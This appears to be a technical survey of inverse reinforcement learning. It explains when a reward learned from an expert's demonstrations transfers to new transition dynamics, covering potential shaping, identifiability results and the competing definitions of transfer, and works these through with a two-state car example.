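# When a reward learned from demonstrations gives optimal behavior under new transition dynamics

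## Background: decision processes, inverse reinforcement learning and potential shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behavior of an agent who acts well under it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. IRL is used when people can perform a task but cannot easily write down what makes a performance good. The usual example is driving, and Abbeel and Ng note in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another. Demonstrations are easy to collect, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a vehicle manufacturer can learn from its own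 customers.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behavior to R. E. Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from choices. They also recall the economist Robert Lucas's critique that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a pattern fitted to old behavior predicts new behavior poorly. To predict what someone will do in a changed environment, one needs the rewards behind the pattern. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, he and Andrew Ng described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing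 among them. Much of the interest since then has come from the hope that a reward transfers to new settings better than a policy does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether that hope is justified when a reward learned from one car in one city is used to train another car in another city.

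### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a transition law P, a reward r and a discount factor γ. The transition law, also called the dynamics, gives the probability P(s'|s,a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. The reward assigns a number r(s,a) to each state-action pair. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. An initial distribution ν₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.

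A small version of the driving task is enough to show everything that follows. It has two states, slow and fast, and two actions, easing off the accelerator and pressing it. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In a light car, pressing always leads to fast and easing always leads to slow. In a heavy car, pressing when slow leads to fast with probability 0.5, and easing when fast leads to slow with probability 0.5. Otherwise the state stays the same. The driver likes speed, so the reward is 1 for every step that begins in the fast state and 0 for every step that begins in the slow state, regardless of the action.

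A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted total of reward from state s onward, and the corresponding state-action value counts the first action separately:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states s'.

Instead of following a policy through time, one can record how often it visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure does this with discounting:

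μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes these frequencies add up to one. Working with μ instead of the policy makes the expected total reward linear, since it equals the sum of μ(s,a) r(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The policy can still be recovered wherever it visits s, by dividing μ(s,a) by the total frequency of s to get π(a|s). A set of frequencies must satisfy one balance condition per state, called a Bellman flow constraint, to be the occupancy measure of some policy. The frequency of state s must equal (1 − γ)ν₀(s), the share from starting there, plus γ times the frequency with which the agent moves into s from any state, including s itself.

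### Entropy-regularized control

An agent who maximizes reward and nothing else typically uses a single action in each state. That makes a poor model of a human driver, who is inconsistent, and it leaves an observer with little to learn from. Most recent theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularized expert, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness in the choice of action:

E Σ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ H(π(·|sₜ)) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions.

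H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ > 0 sets the weight of the bonus. Gleave and Toyer explain that the bonus accounts for an expert's lapses as random mistakes, so no finite record of choices is impossible under the model. The bonus applies only to the choice of action. If it also covered the randomness of the state transitions, the modeled expert would favor actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes.

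The best policy for this objective has a closed form. Suppose the agent already knows the best attainable value from every next state, and hence Q(s,a). In state s it remains to choose probabilities π(a|s) that maximize Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + λH(π(·|s)). Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a common constant, which enforces that they add up to one, gives

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summed over actions b.

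This is the softmax of Q/λ. Putting it back into the expression gives the maximum itself:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over actions a.

V is the soft value function, and its formula is a log-sum-exp. Together with the definition of Q, this formula gives the soft Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution. The policy can then be written as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Cao and colleagues conclude from this that every action has positive probability, that a higher temperature λ makes the action probabilities more equal, and that the expert becomes an ordinary maximizer as λ goes to zero.

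In the light car, the pedal has the same effect from both states, so V(fast) exceeds V(slow) by exactly the immediate reward of 1. Pressing leads to fast and easing leads to slow, so the two Q-values differ by 0.9 × 1. With λ = 1, the driver therefore presses with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), about 71 percent, in both states.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour generalize from Shannon entropy to any strictly convex regularizer. Their main assumption is that the regularizer is steep, meaning that its gradient grows without bound as an action's probability approaches zero. Steepness ensures that the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability.

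### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions, the discount factor and, for a regularized expert, the temperature, and wants to find r from the expert's trajectories. If these keep visiting every state-action pair, the observer can recover both the policy and the transition law by counting. The share of visits to s in which the expert chose a converges to π(a|s), and the share of those choices that led to s' converges to P(s'|s,a). Cao and colleagues therefore set estimation aside and ask which rewards are consistent with π and P when the observer knows both exactly, and there is always more than one.

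Many different rewards can explain the behavior of an expert who simply maximizes reward. A constant reward always works, because it makes every policy optimal. So does a reward that gives the same positive number to the observed action in each state and zero to all others. Entropy regularization rules out this kind of answer. Under a constant reward, the regularized agent randomizes uniformly, so a driver who presses the pedal 71 percent of the time cannot have a constant reward. The regularized driver's behavior also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling the reward does not change what an ordinary maximizer does, but it makes the regularized driver more decisive, just as halving the temperature would.

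What survives regularization is of another sort. Adding a number c to the reward everywhere raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and changes no choice. More generally, one can pay the agent in advance for reaching a state and take the payment back on arrival. This operation is potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it to help learning algorithms along with extra intermediate rewards. Take any function v of the state and replace r by

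r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

Many papers write the added term as γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where the potential Φ equals −v. The added terms telescope along any trajectory. On average, the −γv(s') expected at one step cancels the discounted +v(s') at the next, leaving only v of the starting state. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from positive rescaling, any other change to the reward can produce a suboptimal policy without further assumptions about the decision process.

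The argument carries over to the regularized expert, because the entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward. One can also read it off the soft Bellman equation. If V solves the equation for r, then V + v solves it for r', since

Q'(s,a) = r'(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) [V(s') + v(s')] = Q(s,a) + v(s).

All Q-values in a state rise by the same v(s), and a common shift does not change the softmax. A lemma in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same for all rewards that differ only in this way, so no amount of data from this one environment can distinguish them. Cao and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity for an entropy-regularized expert in a fixed environment, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action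 spaces over a finite horizon, up to changes on events of probability zero.

### The shaping subspace

Matrix notation turns this family of harmless changes into a geometric object. List the state-action pairs in a fixed order, so that a reward becomes a vector of length |S||A|. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use two matrices with |S||A| rows and |S| columns. The matrix E copies a state function to all actions, (Ev)(s,a) = v(s). The matrix P, which holds the transition law, averages the function over next states, (Pv)(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'). The shaping term is then (E − γP)v, and the set of all such terms is the image of the matrix:

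U_P = im(E − γP) = { Ev − γPv : v any function of the state }.

The same matrix appears in the flow constraints, (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀. Taking the inner product of both sides with v shows that the shaping term adds the same amount, (1 − γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s), to every policy's total. This is the telescoping argument in matrix form. It follows that U_P is perpendicular to the difference between any two occupancy measures, so adding an element of U_P to the reward does not favor any policy over another.

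The dimension of U_P is |S|, the number of states, because different functions on the states give different shaping terms. If two functions gave the same term, their difference v would satisfy (E − γP)v = 0, so v(s) = γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every state and action. At a state where |v| is largest, the right-hand side is γ times an average of values of v, so its absolute value is at most γ times that maximum. Since γ < 1, the maximum must be zero, and the two functions are equal.

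Constants always belong to U_P. If v equals c/(1 − γ) in every state, averaging over next states returns the same number under any transition law, and the shaping term is c everywhere. For every other v the average depends on where the actions lead. The two cars show how much:

| State and action | Shaping term, light car | Shaping term, heavy car |
|---|---|---|
| slow, ease | 0.1 v(slow) | 0.1 v(slow) |
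| slow, press | v(slow) − 0.9 v(fast) | 0.55 v(slow) − 0.45 v(fast) |
| fast, ease | v(fast) − 0.9 v(slow) | 0.55 v(fast) − 0.45 v(slow) |
| fast, press | 0.1 v(fast) | 0.1 v(fast) |

Each column describes a plane in four-dimensional space. If a vector lies in both planes, the first and last rows imply that v is the same for both cars, and the second row then implies that v(slow) = v(fast). So the planes share only the line of constant rewards.

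The transfer problem arises because demonstrations in the source environment determine the reward only up to an element of that environment's U_P. In a target environment with a different transition law, that element may not be a shaping term, and it can then change which policy is optimal.

Suppose the observer of the light car learns a reward that differs from the true one by the shaping term with v(slow) = 0 and v(fast) = 20. The learned reward is 0 for easing when slow, −18 for pressing when slow, 21 for easing when fast and 3 for pressing when fast. It does not look like a preference for speed, but it reproduces the light car's driver exactly, with 71 percent pressing in both states. The penalty of 18 for pressing is offset there because the car is certain to be fast at the next step and to collect the extra 20, worth 18 after discounting. In the heavy car, the penalty applies to every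 attempt, but half of the attempts fail. Solving the soft Bellman equation for the heavy car with the true reward gives a driver who presses 69 percent of the time. The learned reward gives one who presses 31 percent of the time, and so favors going slowly.

The problem remains even if the reward also depends on the next state. Shaping then adds v(s) − γv(s'), where s' is the state the car actually reaches, and this does not change which policies are optimal under any transition law. But the demonstrations also allow other changes to the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a further ambiguity in such rewards. The observer can shift reward among the possible next states as long as the average under the source's transition law stays the same, and can assign any reward to transitions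 that never occur there. In the light car, pressing the pedal never leaves a slow car slow, so the observer can give that outcome any reward, even though it happens half the time in the heavy car.

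## What counts as successful transfer

In the heavy car, the learned reward made the driver press the pedal 31 percent of the time instead of 69. Other rewards that fit the light car's driver equally well do much better there. Each of them equals the true reward plus a shaping term of the light car, and its effect in the heavy car depends on a single number, w = v(fast) − v(slow). Such a reward pays 0.9w less for pressing than for easing, in both states. In its favor, pressing raises the chance of being fast at the next step by one half, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × D, where D is the value of the fast state minus that of the slow state. Since the odds of pressing are the same in both states, D also equals the difference between the two Q-values of easing, so D = 1 + w + 0.45D. Solving for D gives

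log-odds of pressing = −0.9w + 0.45D ≈ 0.082 (10 − w).

The true reward has w = 0 and the reward that failed has w = 20.

Transfer regret puts a number on the failure. It is the value that the agent loses in the target environment, by the standard of the true reward r, by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward r̂:

regret(r̂, P) = V_P(r; π_r) − V_P(r; π_r̂).

Here π_r and π_r̂ are the optimal policies for the true reward r and the learned reward r̂ under the target's transition law P, and V_P(r; π) is the expected discounted return of policy π under r. Exact transfer means zero regret. Transfer up to ε means regret of at most ε, and universal transfer means transfer to every transition law on the same states and actions.

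The formula leaves open whether V includes the entropy bonus. In the heavy car the choice makes a large difference:

| w | Share of pressing, regularized driver | Regret with the entropy bonus | Regret without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true reward) | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 71% | 0.007 | 0 |
| 9 | 52% | 0.66 | 0 |
| 11 | 48% | 0.99 | 8.18 |
| 20 | 31% | 3.17 | 8.18 |

In the last column, the heavy car's driver is an ordinary maximizer, who always presses if w is below 10 and never if it is above 10. A driver who starts slow and never presses earns none of the available reward. With the bonus, regret grows smoothly as w moves away from zero.

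### Definitions in the literature

Published definitions of success differ in which rewards must transfer, to which targets, how exactly, and whether the loss includes the entropy term.

An early definition, which applies to a single reward, comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call a reward r' "disentangled" with respect to the true reward r and a set of transition laws if r' and r have the same optimal policy under every law in the set. For entropy-regularized agents, this is equivalent to saying that, under each law, the Q-functions of r' and r differ only by a function of the state. They mention that the definition could include a notion of suboptimality, but leave this to future work.

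Their own algorithm shows why they needed the concept. In its unrestricted form, it returns the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as the reward. For the light car this is, up to a constant, the reward with w = −1, which gives 0.9 for pressing and nothing for easing. Because these values are the same in both states, the reward copies the source policy and makes an agent press 71 percent of the time in any car. In the heavy car the loss is only 0.007, but in a car with swapped pedals, where pressing always leads to slow and easing to fast, a driver who likes speed would choose the wrong pedal 71 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues report that in some of their experiments such a reward merely encouraged mimicry of the expert and failed after the environment changed.

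Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when rewards learned from two experts generalize to a new environment. Both experts are entropy-regularized and have the same true reward, but one acts in an environment with transition law T¹ and discount factor γ₁, and the other in one with T² and γ₂. The pairs (T¹, γ₁) and (T², γ₂) generalize to a third pair (T³, γ₃) if every reward compatible with both experts leads to an optimal policy in the third environment. The definition extends to more than two experts.

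In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stated a similar requirement for a whole set of targets, and added safety constraints, which keep the expected discounted total of a cost below a threshold b. Write RL_{P,b}(r) for the set of optimal occupancy measures for reward r under transition law P and threshold b. Inverse reinforcement learning from one source generalizes to a set 𝒫 of laws and a set ℬ of thresholds if

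RL_{P,b}(r) = RL_{P,b}(r') for all P in 𝒫, all b in ℬ and every pair of consistent rewards r, r'.

The true reward does not appear in the formula, but it is consistent as long as the reward class contains it. So if all consistent rewards agree with one another, they also agree with the true one.

A year later Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour returned to the single learned reward and allowed a margin of error. A reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set 𝒫 if

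SubOpt_P(r, RL_P(r̂)) ≤ ε for all P in 𝒫,

and exactly transferable if this holds with ε = 0. SubOpt is the transfer regret defined above, including the regularizer, up to the factor 1 − γ that comes with occupancy measures. The same ε must hold for every law in the set. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the same notion over a finite horizon and a finite set of available environments, and minimize the largest regret in that set.

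In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) leave out the entropy term in the target. They object that a yes-or-no definition labels a problem as prone to failure without measuring how bad the failure would be. They instead choose the target policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all consistent rewards, and report that regret as the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. This measure is useful only if the rewards are bounded. In the heavy car example, w can be arbitrarily large in either direction, so every policy does arbitrarily badly under some consistent reward. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make the same point about unbounded rewards and prefer an average over a bounded set of consistent rewards to the worst case. They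 again leave out the entropy term in the target, even for experts who were regularized in the source.

| Definition | Rewards that must transfer | Targets | Tolerance | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | one given reward | a chosen set of laws | none | included |
| Rolland and colleagues | all that fit every observed expert | one environment | none | included |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023 | all consistent rewards in the class | a chosen set of laws and thresholds | none | any convex regularizer, or none |
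| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024 | the returned reward | a chosen set of laws | ε | included |
| Lazzati and Metelli, *Robustness* | all consistent rewards within bounds | one environment | reported as a number | left out |

Statistical work often selects one reward in advance, which avoids the question of which rewards must transfer. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, called an anchor, which leaves exactly one consistent reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers, among other quantities, the value of an agent who maximizes one fixed pseudo-reward under a known new transition law. Such a target is well defined and can be estimated, but whether it describes the real driver depends on the convention.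 Setting the reward for easing to zero in both states of the light car, a natural-looking anchor, selects the reward with w = −1, which copies the source policy. Bounds on regret under the selected reward do not limit the driver's actual loss unless the anchor is right.

### Which definitions imply which

A regularized agent has only one optimal policy, so if every policy visits every state, only that policy has zero regret. Exact transferability, as defined in 2024, is therefore the same property as disentanglement. The 2023 definition is stronger because it requires every consistent reward to be disentangled for the chosen transition laws. With a single expert, a single target with the same discount factor, and no safety constraints, the 2023 definition reduces to that of Rolland and colleagues. All of these properties become harder to satisfy as the set of targets grows, and exact transfer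 implies transfer up to any ε.

A single reward can also transfer by luck. If an algorithm happened to return w = 0 for the light car, that reward would be universally transferable, but no one could tell from the demonstrations, because disentanglement and ε-transferability both depend on the unknown true reward. A requirement on all rewards consistent with the demonstrations is easier to verify. For regularized experts, one can check it from the transition laws and discount factors before collecting any demonstrations, and Rolland and colleagues express it as a rank condition.

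The stronger definition is also incomplete, because it covers only rewards that are exactly consistent with the expert. A reward learned from finite data fits the expert only approximately, so it may not be one of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example in which every exact fit would transfer to all transition laws, but optimizing a reward that nearly fits gives a poor policy in a new environment. Their later definition therefore refers to the returned reward and includes a tolerance.

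Exact transfer with the entropy term implies exact transfer without it. If two rewards give the same regularized policy in the target, they differ by a shaping term under the target's transition law, and such a term preserves the ranking of all policies with or without the entropy term. The converse fails, as the reward with w = 9 shows. With this reward, an ordinary maximizer acts optimally in the heavy car, but a regularized driver presses 52 percent of the time instead of 69.

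### Identifying a reward and transferring it

Identification depends only on the source environment, while transfer also depends on the target. The true reward is identified up to a constant if every reward consistent with the demonstrations equals the true reward plus a number that is the same for all states and actions. This is sufficient for universal transfer, because adding a constant to the reward does not change which policies are optimal under any transition dynamics.

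Recovering the true reward is not necessary for successful transfer. The simplest counterexample is a target with the same transition law as the source. By definition, the observed expert is optimal for every consistent reward. With a strictly convex regularizer, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, so planning with any consistent reward in the same environment recovers the expert's policy, which is also optimal for the true reward. Even the reward with w = 20 therefore transfers exactly to a second light car. The argument fails without regularization, because a constant reward is then consistent with any expert but cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones, even in the source environment.

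A less trivial case comes from Rolland and colleagues, who placed an agent on a grid where wind pushes it one step at a time. The wind direction is part of the state, but the agent's actions don't affect it. Adding a bonus whenever the wind blows north would therefore raise every policy's total by the same amount, so demonstrations can't show whether the true reward includes such a bonus, however many experts provide them. In their experiment with 400 states, the reward recovered from four experts who had faced different wind distributions still differed from the true reward by more than a constant, yet it produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. The part of the reward that can't be identified doesn't change which policy is optimal as long as the agent can't influence the wind, so the recovered reward transfers to environments with this structure but not to all environments.

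Transfer to a rich enough family of transition laws requires identifying the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if every reward consistent with the demonstrations transfers to all laws in some neighborhood of the source law, those rewards can differ only by a constant. One way to achieve this is to restrict the reward class, for example to functions of the state alone, as Fu and colleagues propose.

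### Standing assumptions

All of these definitions compare environments with the same states and actions, since otherwise the learned reward would have no values for some of the target's state-action pairs. The states that matter in the target must also be reachable in the source. Villin and colleagues note that an observer cannot detect reward changes at unreachable states, so the learned reward is arbitrary at those states, which matters if the target leads there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule this out by assuming that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, which a suitable starting distribution guarantees.

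Most results also assume that the observer knows the expert's temperature λ. The temperature acts as the unit of reward, so Hao and colleagues set it to 1 in the source and express the target's temperature relative to it. An observer who assumes 0.5 when the truth is 1 recovers rewards half as large. Planning at 0.5 in the target cancels the mistake, but planning at the true temperature of 1 makes the heavy car's driver press 60 percent of the time instead of 69. According to Villin and colleagues, their guarantees still hold if the temperature is wrong, with an extra error proportional to the expert's resulting suboptimality.

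The most important assumption is that the true reward is the same function of state and action in both environments. It can fail even when the person's aims stay the same. Suppose the driver of the light car gets a reward of 0.9 for each arrival in the fast state. A reward on state-action pairs has to average over next states, r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) r̄(s,a,s'), so it depends on the transition law. In the light car it is 0.9 for pressing and 0 for easing, and an observer might learn exactly these numbers. In the car with swapped pedals, the driver still wants to arrive in the fast state, but now the reward of 0.9 is for easing. A driver with the correct reward eases 71 percent of the time, while a driver with the transferred reward presses 71 percent of the time, with a regret of 3.8. The observer made no error in the source environment, and more demonstrations from the light car would not help.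 Writing the reward as a function of the next state would express the driver's aim correctly in both cars, but would add the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues found in such rewards.

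## What one expert in one environment reveals

Suppose the observer knows an entropy-regularized expert's policy π and the transition law P exactly. The policy satisfies π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms, writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states s'.

The observer can compute the first term but not the other two, because V depends on the unknown reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the demonstrations do not restrict V at all. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and any function v of the state. Then there is exactly one reward that has π as its optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

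r_v(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

We can verify this by planning with r_v, using v as the value of the next state. This gives the state-action value Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The softmax of Q/λ is π, and λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals v(s) because the action probabilities sum to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equation.

It remains to rule out a second solution V. Let g = (V − v)/λ. Inserting V into the soft Bellman equation for r_v leaves

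exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ P(s'|s,a) g(s')), with the outer sum over actions a.

The right-hand side is γ times a weighted average of values of g, so g(s) lies between γ min g and γ max g. At the state where g is smallest, min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ < 1, min g cannot be negative. Similarly, at the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere and V = v.

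The family r_v contains every consistent reward, since each of them has some soft value function and the first formula recovers the reward from it. If V now stands for the value function of the true reward r, subtraction gives

r_v − r = (E − γP)(v − V).

As v ranges over all functions of the state, the right-hand side ranges over the shaping subspace U_P. The set of consistent rewards is therefore r + U_P, so the true reward is identified up to potential shaping.

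Counting dimensions gives the same result. The reward has |S||A| unknown entries, and the policy has only |A| − 1 independent numbers per state because its probabilities add up to one. This leaves |S| free dimensions. For the light car, there are four unknowns and two observed numbers, so two dimensions are free. One is the constant, and the other is the number w that determined what happened in the heavy car.

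### Present reward and future value

The observer learns how much better one action is than another in total, since λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b). The demonstrations do not show how much of that advantage comes at once and how much comes later. In the light car, pressing is worth 0.9 more than easing, and every choice of v divides this advantage differently:

| Assumed v(fast) − v(slow) | Immediate advantage of pressing | Later advantage | Total |
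|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 (true value function) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 21 | −18 | 18.9 | 0.9 |

The last row is the reward that failed in the heavy car. The first row assumes the driver presses the pedal for its own sake. Cao and colleagues find this assumption in many maximum-entropy methods, which give each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the transition probabilities. They interpret these methods as implicitly assuming that the value function is constant and the expert is myopic.

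When v = 0, the reward is λ log π, the copy of the policy that the unrestricted algorithm of Fu and colleagues returns. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for finite horizons, if the reward class consists of the functions λ log p, for p in some class of policies, then the usual min-max form of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to behavioral cloning, which fits p to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. The equivalence also holds for finite samples.

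One more number per state would identify the reward, such as the average reward under the expert's policy, an anchor of the kind Hao and colleagues use. Averaging r_v over the policy gives −λH(π(·|s)) plus the entry for s of (I − γP_π)v, where P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under π. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that I − γP_π is always invertible, so these averages determine v and therefore the reward. Without such outside knowledge, a method has to adopt a convention, such as the normalization that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses to select one reward from the family. A second expert in a suitably different environment can also supply the missing information.

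A deadline sometimes does the same with a single expert. Suppose the light car's driver starts slow, makes only two choices and gets nothing for the final state. The second choice can't affect any later reward, and the driver presses 50 percent of the time in both states, so the observer concludes that pressing has no immediate advantage. The driver presses 71 percent of the time at the first choice, and only a reward difference of 1 between fast and slow can then explain this. The reward with w = 20 would make the driver ease off almost every time at the second choice.

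Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that do not change over time, assuming the observer knows the terminal reward. Every state must also be reachable at a common time, and different action sequences must produce sufficiently varied visits to the states. If the reward may change from step to step, the full ambiguity returns, with a separate function v for each time.

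### Other regularizers

Entropy enters the derivation through the logarithm, so it is not obvious whether experts with other regularizers reveal as much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour answered this in 2023 by treating the expert's problem as convex optimization over occupancy measures. The expert chooses μ to maximize r·μ − f(μ), where f is a convex regularizer. This regularizer can be a penalty on the policy, averaged over the states visited. They prove that if the penalty is strictly convex in the policy, then f is strictly convex in μ.

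Their characterization uses two notions from convex analysis:

- A subgradient of f at μ is a vector g with f(μ') ≥ f(μ) + g·(μ' − μ) for every μ' in the domain of f. Where f is differentiable, the gradient is the only one.
- The normal cone at μ is the set of vectors h with h·(μ' − μ) ≤ 0 for every occupancy measure μ'. These are the rewards for which μ would be optimal without a regularizer.

Leaving aside safety constraints, which add further terms when they bind, the theorem is that μ is optimal for r if and only if

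r = g + h, with g a subgradient of f at μ and h in the normal cone at μ.

If r = g + h, then r·(μ' − μ) ≤ f(μ') − f(μ) for every μ', so no other occupancy measure does better than μ. The converse follows from the Moreau–Rockafellar theorem, which gives conditions under which the subgradients of a sum are the sums of subgradients. These conditions hold if at least one occupancy measure is positive at every state-action pair.

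Each element of the normal cone is a shaping term from U_P minus a nonnegative amount at each state-action pair with μ(s,a) = 0. The shaping terms come from the flow constraints, which are equalities and so allow changes in both directions. The subtractions come from the requirement that frequencies cannot be negative, and lowering the reward of an unused action never gives the expert a reason to use it.

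For entropy, f(μ) = λ Σ μ(s,a) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is μ(s,a) divided by the total frequency of s. Differentiating the logarithm produces two extra terms that cancel, so the gradient is λ log π. Because all action probabilities are positive, nothing can be subtracted, and the theorem reduces to λ log π + U_P, the family that Cao and colleagues found.

The policy determines the reward up to shaping because f is steep. The gradient of a steep f is unbounded near the boundary, where some frequency is zero, so f has no subgradient there. By the theorem, no reward can make an occupancy measure on the boundary optimal. In the interior, a differentiable f has exactly one gradient, so only the shaping terms remain free. Strict convexity alone makes the policy unique for each reward, but it does not ensure that the policy determines the reward up to shaping.

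### A regularizer that loses information

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the difference with an example that has one state, two actions and the reward [0, 2]. Because there is only one state, the occupancy measure is the policy, and U_P contains only constants.

With the entropy regularizer f(μ) = Σ μ(a) log μ(a), the expert's policy is the softmax of the reward [0, 2], or [0.12, 0.88]. The gradient of f at this policy, log μ + 1, is [−1.13, 0.87]. Adding 1.13 to both entries gives back [0, 2]. Every reward consistent with this policy has a gap of 2 between the actions.

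Now let f(μ) = ‖μ‖²/2, half the sum of squared probabilities. If the second action has probability p, the objective is 2p − ((1 − p)² + p²)/2, with derivative 3 − 2p. This is positive for all p ≤ 1, so the optimal policy is [0, 1] and the gradient of f there is also [0, 1]. Since the expert never takes the first action, lowering that action's reward by any amount leaves the policy optimal. The observed policy is therefore consistent with any reward in which the second action's reward exceeds the first's by at least 1, including the true gap of 2 and a gap of 100.

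The squared norm loses information only at the boundary. If the gap d lies strictly between −1 and 1, the policy is p = (1 + d)/2, so the observer can solve for d exactly.

With more than one state, the loss can affect transfer. If the light car's driver has the penalty ½ Σ π(a|s)² in each state and gets a reward of 2 for each step that begins in the fast state, the driver always presses. The driver would also always press with a reward of 1.12, so the observer can't tell the two rewards apart. In the heavy car, the driver still always presses with a reward of 2, but presses 96 percent of the time with a reward of 1.12. Under entropy regularization, the observer could have distinguished the rewards in the light car, because the driver would press 86 percent of the time with a reward of 2 and 73 percent with a reward of 1.12.

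### Unvisited states

An entropy-regularized expert visits every state that any policy can reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this by showing that if a path to a state has positive probability under some policy, it also has positive probability under every policy that never rules out an action.

An observer sees no choices at a state that no policy can reach, so all |A| rewards there are free, whereas a visited state adds only one free dimension.

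If the regularizer is not steep, an expert may also avoid a state it could reach. From this the observer learns only an upper bound on the rewards in that state, which can be arbitrarily low but not high enough to have made going there worthwhile. When the expert has no regularizer (f = 0), the observer gets many such inequalities and few equations.

### A wrong temperature or discount factor

The theorem of Cao and colleagues holds for any policy that gives every action positive probability, any temperature λ > 0 and any discount factor γ below 1. An observer who assumes the wrong λ or γ therefore still finds rewards that fit perfectly. Every such policy is optimal for some reward, so a good fit in one environment is no evidence that the assumed values are right or that the expert optimizes anything.

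A wrong temperature λ' only rescales the reward, so the consistent rewards become (λ'/λ) r + U_P.

The discount factor also changes the shaping subspace. If the observer assumes γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, a reward of 1.8 per fast step explains the driver's behavior in the light car exactly, since 0.5 × 1.8 is again 0.9. The observer would then predict that the driver presses 65 percent of the time in the heavy car, but the actual rate is 69 percent.

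Assuming the wrong regularizer can distort the inferred reward in other ways. Some experts' objectives include a relative-entropy penalty for departing from a habitual policy π₀. This regularizer is also steep, with gradient λ log(π/π₀). An observer who assumes plain entropy adds λ log π₀ to the inferred reward, mistaking the habit for a preference.

### Exact policies and samples

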